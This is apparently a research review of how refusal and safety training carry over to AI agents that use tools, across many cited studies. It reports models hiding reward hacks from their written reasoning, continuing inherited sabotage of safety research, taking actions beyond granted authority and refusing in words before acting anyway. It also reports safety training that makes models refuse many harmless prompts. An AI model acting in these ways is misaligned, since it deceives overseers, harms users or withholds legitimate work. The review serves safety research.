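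The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful calls. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B. Fetching a page is a mild action, though, and a model could reasonably read a source before deciding whether to help. After fetching the page, the models gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average.

The models' existing training had some influence on their tool calls. The small open models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, but for 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the same pattern, fetching it for 93% to 99% of the harmless requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones.

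Nawal and colleagues also changed parts of the harmful requests to see which parts affected the models' decisions. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the call rate by 19 percentage points on average. Replacing the topic raised it by 8 points, and removing specific details by 7. When a request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time. Their decisions therefore depended on more than alarming words, although the rewritten requests differed in several ways at once.

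Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with answers. The training data contained no tool descriptions, calls or results, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. The table shows how often the models fetched the page.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
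|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, refusal training carried over to tool calls, which the training had never included. Mistral Nemo and Hermes made about two thirds fewer harmful calls and still handled nearly all the harmless requests. These are large effects from only 80 refusals, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that text and tool calls are entirely separate.

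The other four models show that the transfer isn't reliable. Llama 3.2 made fewer harmful calls but also became less willing to fetch pages for harmless requests. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen repeated tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one run per model, so a different recipe might have worked better for some of them. The harmless test was also an easy one, a request for a summary, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would still fetch a page about a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason.

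A second experiment supports the connection. Just before the models decided whether to make a call, the researchers steered them with a refusal direction computed from chats without tools. Compared with steering in a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama 3.1. Refusal training also had its largest effect in Mistral Nemo and its smallest in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, however, steering raised the call rate by 11.9 points. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model, so the sizes of these effects are only roughly comparable.

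Counting only tool calls can make a model look safer than it is. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it gave a harmful answer without the tool on another 59.5%.

The successful transfer could still come from a shallow change. The first token of a response can begin either a refusal or a tool call, and the probabilities of all possible first tokens must add up to one. Suppose a model begins with a call 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. If training on written refusals raises the chance of a refusal to 70%, the chance of a call can't be more than 30%, even if the model has learned nothing about tools. But this would protect the user only if the model stopped after refusing, and many of these models wrote a refusal and then made the call.

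## What does training a model as an agent change, token by token?

Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse in words and checked whether their tool calls changed. Developers who build agents, by contrast, usually train a model on records of ordinary tasks done with tools, and these records seldom contain anything to refuse. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured how this training affects a model's refusals.

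The researchers trained three open chat models as separate agents for web browsing and coding, using only harmless examples. To test the web agents, they built seven mock websites, including a shop and a forum. A program checked the state of the website to see whether an agent had completed a harmful task. The table shows the web results before and after training.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
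|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

After the training, all three agents completed at least twice as many harmful tasks as before. Much of this increase reflects a gain in ability, though Hahm and colleagues describe it as a loss of safety. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, but they completed more harmful tasks because they had become better at operating websites. The share of harmful tasks that Qwen neither refused nor completed fell from 83% to 30%. Llama both refused less and became more able, as its refusals fell by 24 percentage points and its unfinished attempts by 14.

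The coding results are better evidence that refusal itself weakened. All three open models refused fewer harmful coding tasks after the training, and Llama's refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. Llama also completed more of the harmful tasks (66.1%, up from 43.4%), although its score on ordinary coding tasks did not change. Refusals also fell in two closed models, from 19.9% to 3.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40.1% to 37.0% in GPT-4o-mini.

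The web agents' instructions probably kept refusals low throughout, because they told the agent to try its best not to reject the user's demands.

### Starting an agent's response with "I can't"

Before the agent training, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on the harmful coding tasks began with "I can't". The training shifted probability at the first three tokens away from such phrases and towards the start of an action. A web agent's action usually starts with a hash sign and a short comment naming a button or link, followed by one line of code. The first token of a response that acts instead of refusing can therefore be a hash sign instead of "I", a change that looks like formatting.

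Hahm and colleagues then put the refusal back. They used "I can't" as a prefill for the Llama agents and ran the tests again. (The starting figures differ somewhat from those in the main comparison.)

| | No prefill | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2% | 0% |
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary coding tasks completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |
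| Harmful coding tasks completed | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |

The 100% refusal rate with the prefill on web tasks means little, because the program counts any response that begins with a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal, and the researchers had supplied that phrase in the prefill. The fall in completed harmful tasks is better evidence, because the program reads it from the website, but refusal may not explain all of it. A web agent has to answer with a single line of code, and prose in front of that line could stop the software from recognising the action. In later experiments, the researchers began every web prefill with a hash sign so that the software would treat it as a comment.

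In coding, the prefill had little effect on refusals, and the agent still completed nearly half of the harmful tasks. The format probably explains part of the contrast. A coding agent can write several sentences before putting code between two tags, and the software runs whatever is between them, so the agent can write "I can't" and still act later in the same response. The tasks also differ, since many of the harmful coding tasks look like routine system administration, such as copying a configuration file, and may have given the agent no reason to continue refusing.

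The result limits what we can conclude from the refusal prefills that Qi and colleagues gave to base models. The prefills worked because, in ordinary text, a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Agent training supplies many examples in which the response leads to code, and after enough of them a model that writes "I can't" may go on to act anyway. The opening tokens still affect an agent's behaviour, but how much depends on what the model has learned to write after them.

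The prefill also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, both in coding and on the web.

### Prefills that leave the decision to the model

To find something more selective, Hahm and colleagues searched for prefills automatically:

1. GPT-4o proposes several candidate prefills.
2. The agent tries each one on a few harmless and a few harmful tasks.
3. Each candidate earns one score for the share of harmless tasks without a refusal phrase and another for the share of harmful tasks with one.
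4. The best candidates go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

The search usually found a nearly optimal prefill within three or four rounds. Most of the selected prefills are a sentence or two in which the assistant promises to help with constructive requests and refuse harmful ones, so the model still has to classify the request it has received. None of the selected prefills refuses anything outright.

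With its selected prefill, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. Across the three web agents, the refusal rate rose by an average of 68.3 percentage points. The table shows the coding agents' results.

| Coding agent | Harmful tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% → 35.6% | 71.8% → 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.1% → 29.9% | 85.5% → 82.3% |
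| GLM-4 9B | 1.5% → 63.5% | 72.6% → 74.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% → 73.0% | 70.2% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% → 69.5% | 83.9% → 79.0% |

For Llama, prefilling the conditional sentence produced three times as many refusals as "I can't" did, and it hardly affected ordinary work. The agent had evidently kept some ability to distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, but wasn't using it without the prefill. Even with the prefill, it failed to refuse nearly two thirds of the harmful coding tasks.

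A sentence's position can matter as much as its content. For the Llama web agent, the same search for text to put at the end of the user's prompt achieved a refusal rate of 14.3% at best, compared with 79.4% for a prefill. But text in the prompt can work on other models. Refusals rose a great deal for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, where the researchers used the prompt because the hosting companies don't let users write the start of a response.

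Measurements inside the agents fit the idea that the information survived. Hahm and colleagues trained a probe on chat requests to give positive values for harmful requests and negative values for harmless ones. On harmful web tasks, the Llama agent's average probe value was 6.1 across the whole input but −4.9 at the last token before the response. With the selected prefill, the last-token average was 2.3. The other two agents showed the same change of sign. But these averages cover only harmful tasks, and the prefills mention harm or refusal, so some of the rise may come from their wording.

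Another experiment added the probe's direction to the Llama agent's activations as it wrote. At a high enough strength, this made the agent refuse 95.9% of harmful tasks, but also 98.0% of harmless ones. The agent was no longer deciding which tasks to refuse, whereas with the selected prefill it mostly still was.

### Which parts of a trajectory change most?

Hahm and colleagues looked at the first three tokens of a response, but an agent may write thousands more. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token distributions over entire coding trajectories and sorted the token positions by their role.

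One training method has the agent attempt a programming task and then write a short explanation of what it assumed, what the evidence showed and what it should do next time. The model is trained to predict only the explanation, not the actions. After 20 updates, Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, up from 44.2%. GRPO, which rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0% after 40 updates.

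For the token comparison, the researchers updated the model once, using 255 explanations of 64 attempts. They then computed the KL divergence between the model before and after the update at each position in the original trajectories, which contain 1,085,552 tokens written by the agent. The earlier version came first in the formula and had written the text, whereas Lin and colleagues used text from the fine-tuned model. The researchers averaged the results within each task and then across tasks.

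| Role of the token | Mean KL divergence, in units of 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.7 |
| Other text | 3.1 |
| Arguments of tool calls | 1.7 |
| Format delimiters | 0.4 |
| Tool-call syntax | 0.2 |

Reasoning changed more than three times as much as tool-call arguments, and over 20 times as much as the syntax. All the changes were very small. A divergence of 0.00057 nats corresponds to raising one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to about 51.7%. At 56% of positions, the measured divergence was no larger than the numerical error of the calculation.

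The changes still add up over a whole trajectory. Each trajectory contains about 17,000 tokens from the agent, so the average divergence per token adds up to about 5.3 nats. By the chain rule, the trained model would typically be about 200 times less likely than the untrained one to write the same run, given the same tool results. This figure is rough because the researchers chose equal numbers of successful and failed attempts.

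The averages also hide some large changes. Among the positions with the highest divergence in each trajectory, the top one, at 0.78 nats, was in the middle of a variable name in a script the agent wrote as a tool-call argument. The second was a line break in a badly formed tool call, and the third was part of a value in a software test. A list of frequent words could easily miss all three as well.

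The model's predictions changed more where the agent searched for or read files than where it edited them. They also changed more in the first tenth of a run than in the last (4.1 against 3.0 in the same units), but this decline is much gentler than the one at the start of a chat answer.

These results have serious limits. Light and colleagues measured one update to a model that developers had already fine-tuned for chat and tool use, so nearly all the difference between a base model and an agent was already present. They also trained it on explanations, which resemble reasoning far more than tool calls, and that alone could have made reasoning change the most. Syntax could change little in any case, because a model that knows the format can predict most of it with near-certainty. Neither Light and colleagues nor Hahm and colleagues compared a true base model with a finished agent over whole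 trajectories, so neither study provides an agent equivalent of the 77.7% agreement that Lin and colleagues found in chat.

Training on explanations did affect actions, though. GPT-6 Astra labelled each turn in a set of the original model's trajectories as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. After ten updates, the model trained on explanations gave a higher probability than the original model did to 32.4% of the correct turns and 21.2% of the incorrect ones. After ten updates with GRPO, the model did so for 44.1% of the correct turns and 45.3% of the incorrect ones. Each turn includes both reasoning and actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool calls, but it suggests that prose alone can teach a model which steps to prefer.

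Tool arguments may matter a lot even if training changes them only slightly. In reinforcement learning for agents, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that action tokens supplied most of the useful training signal, although there were far more reasoning tokens. The model's uncertainty about its action tokens was closely related to how much the outcome varied. Giving reasoning tokens less weight in training, and uncertain action tokens more, improved results over GRPO by an average of 34.6 percentage points across four environments.

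### Control tokens

Chat formats use special control tokens to mark where a turn or a tool call begins and ends. These tokens are neither style nor content, since the user never sees them and they contain no information about the task. But the software can't find a tool call without them.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, watched these tokens while they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. The models practised on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. In Qwen2.5, the breakdown went through recognisable stages:

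1. At first, the model wrote either a well-formed tool call or an ordinary reply.
2. Fragments of tool-call markers began to appear inside ordinary replies.
3. The probability of certain control tokens rose sharply, until the typical output was a marker that opens a tool call followed at once by the marker that ends the turn.

An agent in the last stage does nothing. Qwen2.5's benchmark score fell from 3.5% to zero, and Qwen3's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

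Hao and colleagues argue that the models still had the ability to use tools, but that the control tokens were hiding it. To test this, they ran versions of Qwen2.5 on a second benchmark in two formats, the one used in training and one that wrote tool calls differently.

| Training | Average score, format from training | Average score, different format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 24.8 |
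| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 0.0 |

The model that had collapsed in one format worked almost normally in the other. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect, as the model could then call tools only in the format it had practised. In both cases, the format determined whether the model could use an ability it still had.

This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis in one respect, since training changed access to an ability more than the ability itself. But the change matters, because an agent that can't open a tool call can't do anything for its user. The result also shows why the low figure for syntax in Light and colleagues' table isn't reassuring on its own, since syntax may hardly change in a successful update and still be where training fails.

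The claim that ability survived holds only for simple tasks, because every version, including the untrained one, scored zero in the different format on the multi-step part of the second benchmark. The models were also very small. Hao and colleagues prevented the collapse by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised updates, which raised the best scores on the first benchmark to 25.8% for Qwen2.5 and 23.3% for Qwen3.

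### Behaviour stored in the chat template

Control tokens also appear before the user's message, where the model only reads them. A chat template, the fixed format around each message, usually begins every request with the same few markers and default system prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that fine-tuning can attach a new behaviour to these shared tokens, which then trigger it in conversations on unrelated subjects.

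In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow field begins to behave badly in general. To study this, researchers fine-tuned chat models to give wrong financial advice and then asked them general questions. To find out which part of the input triggered the bad behaviour, they replaced ten random tokens at a time with similar ones, such as a capitalised version of the same word. A judge model scored the answers for alignment.

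| Tokens replaced | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| In the template before the question | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| In the question | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| In the template after the question | 44.2 | 49.5 |

Changing the user's question had almost no effect on misalignment on average, but small changes to the opening of the template that left the question intact removed much of it. The template changes might simply have disturbed the model, since it had never seen the altered template in training.

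A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. A language model stores internal values for each token it reads, and later positions use them through attention. Zhao and colleagues kept the template the same but replaced the stored values for its opening with those from the model before fine-tuning. The misaligned model still processed everything after the opening. For Llama, the alignment score rose from 40.8 to 90.4. The opening comes before the question, so its contribution to the misalignment can't depend on what the user asks.

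Zhang and colleagues restored refusals by inserting the assistant header, which is also part of the template, into a response. In both cases, tokens with no meaning of their own strongly affect what the model does because they appeared in every training example.

The piggyback result shows a limitation of measuring token distribution shift. The measurements cover only positions in the response, so a researcher could find the shifted tokens there and still miss that much of the cause lies in the template before the question.

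The main experiments used chat models and deliberately bad advice, so they don't show how much an ordinary agent's behaviour depends on its template. But Zhao and colleagues also trained models to call tools, abstain or refuse in one field only. When they kept the template's internal values close to the originals during training, the behaviour spread to other subjects 54.3% less on average. In an agent, a habit learned on one kind of task could therefore spread to others through the format they share.

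### When reasoning and conduct change in opposite directions

Reasoning changed most in Light and colleagues' comparison, but what a model writes about its work can change differently from the work itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google searched an existing training run for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

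Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions give a fair count of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 by the end. The model would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the later 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, far less than the fall in hacking-related words suggests. The model would have been hacking more often and saying less about each hack it did mention.

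Google compared this run with a similar one that hid the reasoning from the training process. In that second run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning it. The first run was small, and no production model came from it. But anyone who compared only its reasoning before and after training would have thought the model was cheating less, when its solutions showed that it was cheating more.

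## Does the distinction hold over a long agent run?

The term "early tokens" is clear for a single chat answer but ambiguous for an agent run, because the model starts a new turn whenever a tool result or user message comes back. It can mean the tokens at the start of the run or those at the start of each turn, and the two meanings lead to different predictions about safety.

### Early in the run or early in each turn?

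Each turn may be a fresh start, because an agent's software inserts the assistant header every time. Zhang and colleagues found that this header can bring back refusals even deep in a harmful answer.

The other possibility is that earlier text keeps influencing later steps, so a run that has begun a harmful task works like a very long prefill.

In an invented example, an agent has a 20% chance of refusing a harmful task in its first turn. With fresh starts, the chance remains 20% in every later turn. With carry-over, it falls to 1% once the agent has begun to comply. The chance of working for n turns without refusing is

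- fresh starts: 0.80ⁿ
- carry-over: 0.80 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

Over ten turns, this gives 11% with fresh starts and 73% with carry-over.

Fresh starts also have a drawback, because they give a persistent user more chances. If an agent independently refuses a request 95% of the time, a user who asks ten times will succeed at least once in 40% of runs. If the first refusal carried over and lowered the chance of later compliance to 0.5% per turn, that would fall to 9%.

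Researchers can therefore check whether an agent recovers in a run that has already gone wrong, and whether an agent that has refused keeps refusing.

### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested recovery in a simulated stock market. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift from the goal at each step:

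drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money working against it) / total money

An agent with three quarters of its money in the right shares scores 0.25, and one that follows the goal completely scores zero.

All the newer models showed little or no drift over 30 steps of their own. The researchers then had them take over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

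Carry-over therefore seems strong in some models and weak in others. However, the models inherited a portfolio as well as a text. In a related experiment, several of them invested new money correctly but kept the shares the earlier agent had bought, and keeping those shares also counts as drift.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a test closer to harmful behaviour. Four Claude models worked as research agents inside an AI company, and none sabotaged safety research unprompted. The institute then placed them in runs where earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. The earlier sabotage therefore carried over in only a small share of cases, although a model that doesn't continue it may still fail to report it.

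These tests are indirect evidence about real runs. UK AISI notes that a model may never encounter such a context in practice, although it could inherit a run from another model. A model may also notice that it didn't take the earlier actions itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could pass such a test by reporting bad actions only when it recognises them as planted.

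### Refusal and ability in a long context

A long run also fills the context with text unrelated to harm. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such text on four models using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tool-use tasks with harmless counterparts. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding to the prompt, using random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

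With random padding after the task, refusals moved in opposite directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast went from refusing about 80% to refusing between 10% and 40% (the paper gives both figures). Its score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000.
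- DeepSeek-V3.1 changed less. Its refusals dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its context window.
- GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

Lost ability makes these results hard to interpret. A model can fail a harmful task because it refuses or because it can't do the work, so roughly

score on harmful tasks = share not refused × success on the rest

The share of harmful tasks that GPT-4.1-nano did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.32, which closely matches the threefold fall in its score on harmful tasks. The check is rough because models sometimes refused harmless tasks too and could earn partial credit before refusing. But it suggests that lost ability did more than added caution to make the model less harmful.

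A loss of ability can also distort the refusal rate. A model that can't find its task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and a judge may count that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. Grok refused less often but didn't complete more harmful tasks, because it could no longer complete even harmless ones.

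Some refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call. In Grok, the share of refusals that came this late rose as the context grew. This fits the idea that each turn is a fresh start, which gives the model another chance to refuse.

Padding in a prompt is also a poor imitation of a real run, because the text in a real run comes from the agent's own work. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) comes fairly close, with 12 models in debugging sessions of 5 to 25 turns. Eight rules appeared near the start of each session, five prohibitions and three requirements. In most trials discussed here, the context also held 20 extra tool descriptions.

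Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The amount of text in the context, not the number of turns, predicted failures. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

An early instruction lost influence here, which neither the fresh-start idea nor the carry-over idea predicts. But all the rules were about format. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, not to avoid bullet points, so models may follow safety rules for longer.

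### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, separated refusal from ability more clearly. They hid 100 harmful requests in up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some versions contained the whole request, while others spread its meaning over two to four incomplete fragments that the model had to combine to work out the aim. The final question was always neutral.

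The table shows the average share of safe responses, meaning those that a judge model did not rate as fulfilling the harmful aim.

| Added text | Request stated in full | Aim inferred from fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Most models still handled explicit requests safely in a long context, although Gemini 3 Flash's safety rate fell to 55%. Safety rates fell much further when models had to infer the aim, even with no added text.

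A failure to combine the fragments doesn't seem to explain this drop. When Fu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b fragments of harmless aims, it reconstructed at least 95% of the aims, even in the longest contexts. At that length, it responded safely to harmful fragments only 40% to 53% of the time.

Part of the problem may be that models decide whether to refuse too early. A model can recognise an explicit request as harmful before it writes anything, but it may recognise an inferred aim only after some reasoning, when a habit of refusing in the first few tokens no longer helps. At 64,000 tokens, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe responses from 12% to 63%. The researchers also read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and found that at low effort it usually combined the fragments without identifying the harm.

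They also tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Model | Safe, explicit request | Safe, inferred aim | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both trained models would look perfect if they were tested only on explicit requests. Training also improved their responses to aims they had to infer, so it taught them more than to react to a harmful sentence. However, both models began refusing more than a third of harmless prompts.

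### Failures after several safe turns

During an agent's run, a harmful aim may emerge gradually through requests that each look reasonable. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 13 models and 35 workplace scenarios, in more than 2,500 runs averaging 14.7 turns. Another model played the user and adapted its requests to the agent's replies. The software recorded what the agent's tools had changed, so an unsafe action would show up even if the agent's message sounded cautious.

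The table shows how often five of the models took or enabled a forbidden action under different turn limits. The last column shows how often models failed after first refusing.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run | Failed after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 27% |
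| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 60% |

GPT-4o failed in 22% of runs, but a one-turn test would have shown it failing in 5%. Checking only an agent's final message would also have missed 22% of the unsafe runs.

Asif and colleagues examined the timing of failures in 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns, three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11 and all by turn 19. This is a very small sample. Even if 17% of all failures came in the first four turns, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The pattern also can't be typical of every model, since Mistral Large 3 failed in 35% of runs limited to four turns.

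The design makes late failures more likely too. Many of the simulated attackers begin with legitimate requests and save the forbidden one for later, so an agent has little to refuse in the early turns. The results therefore show that short tests miss failures, but not that an agent's safety training weakens over a long run.

GPT-4o's failures also aren't independent from turn to turn. If it had an independent 5% chance of failing in every turn, it would fail in about 54% of 15-turn runs, far above the observed 22%. Some scenarios may be much harder than others, or safe behaviour may carry over from one turn to the next.

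Any such carry-over is far from complete, because agents that refused sometimes acted on the request later. The exact rates are uncertain because the reported figures conflict. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Asif and colleagues report that 4% of adversarial runs began with a refusal and ended unsafely, but also that only 2% ended unsafely at all. The pattern is clearer in weaker models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also describes agents that refused in words and later inspected files or changed data for the same request. It attributes this to software that lets the agent keep planning after a refusal instead of ending the task.

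Continued pressure from the user matters as well as the length of the run. GPT-4o's failure rate was 11% when the simulated user could not see the agent's replies, half the rate when the user could adapt to them.

### Can training on single answers protect later turns?

If each turn is a fresh start, training on single requests should also help in later turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE*, using chat without tools. They trained five models on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer, then tested the models against seven attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages.

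Their method gives more weight to the tokens that lead to a refusal. It compares the original model with a copy whose refusal direction the researchers have removed:

r_j = ln P_original(y_j | context) − ln P_copy(y_j | context)

G_j = r_j + λ · G_{j+1}

Here r_j measures how strongly token y_j depends on the refusal direction, and G_j adds the discounted values of later tokens to r_j. Suppose a refusal begins with "I" and "cannot", with values of 0.8 and 1.0, and ignore the later tokens. With λ = 0.5, "I" gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.3 and "cannot" gets 1.0. "I" receives more weight despite its lower value because it leads to the refusal. A second part of the training makes harmful answers less likely.

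TRACE cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 59.9% to 27.1%. Without credit from later tokens (λ = 0), the rate was 43.6%. Training on single answers can therefore affect later turns, as the fresh-start view predicts, but the transfer depends on the method. Five of the seven other training methods made Llama slightly or substantially more vulnerable to these attacks. Even with TRACE, the most effective attack succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen3.5 9B. TRACE also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%.

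### Is the harm in the tokens at all?

All these studies look for the point at which a model should have refused. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong thing to study in agents. Their reason is that a harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, while the harm of an action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. An agent oversteps when auth(a), the authority that action a uses, is not fully contained in A, the authority granted (auth(a) ⊄ A).

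In the hotel example, a call that cancels booking 4471 is correct when the guest who holds the booking asks for it, and harmful when another guest does. The tokens are the same in both cases. A base model and a fine-tuned model could agree on every token and both cancel the wrong guest's booking. If so, sorting the tokens into classes, stylistic or otherwise, would not show that the call was harmful.

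Li and Zhao say that a safe action must accomplish what the user wants, stay within the granted authority and not follow instructions planted by someone else. A score based only on whether the agent refuses or complies can't detect excess authority. If two agents completed the same harmless task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account, both would get full marks.

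Their evidence comes from earlier studies:

- Some models trained to resist planted instructions learned superficial cues. A single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%.
- In multi-step tasks, such models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% without the training. One of them also carried out a planted request to delete an account, which the same model had refused before the training.
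- Leading models without such training often chose broader tools than they needed. They kept to the least authority necessary from start to finish in under 15% of requests.

From this, Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, and that software outside the model must check each action against the user's authority.

The point about identical tokens is correct, but the conclusion about training doesn't follow from it. A model chooses an action based on its whole context, which often contains information about authority. BLINDSPOT's agents could read the rules that applied and, in some scenarios, check whether a manager had given approval. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) likewise defines its task as detecting a misaligned action before it runs, given the user's instruction, the history and what the agent currently sees. The argument is much stronger where information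 about authority is missing. If a user falsely claims to have approval and the agent has no record to consult, training can't teach the agent to recognise the lie, but it could teach the agent to ask for proof.

Training can still change which actions a model attempts. Training on written refusals sharply reduced harmful tool calls in some of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested. BLINDSPOT gave every model the same tools and rules, yet failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. Some of that range may reflect differences in general ability, since Mistral Large 3 also completed the fewest harmless tasks.

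*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) adds evidence that models can often recognise a harmful task from the text they have. Without special instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful agent tasks. When the researchers added a separate safety-reasoning step and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones. The models' weights did not change, so the result supports the claim that they already had the information needed to recognise harm, but it does not show that training is the best way to use that information.

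Training changes probabilities, however, and an agent may get many chances to fail. Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack ten times, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once in 11% of the combinations, compared with 3% in a single run. An outside check that compares the guest's identity with the booking would stop the wrong cancellation every time, whatever tokens the model produced. But someone has to specify in advance who may do what, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that this is still unsolved for open-ended tasks.
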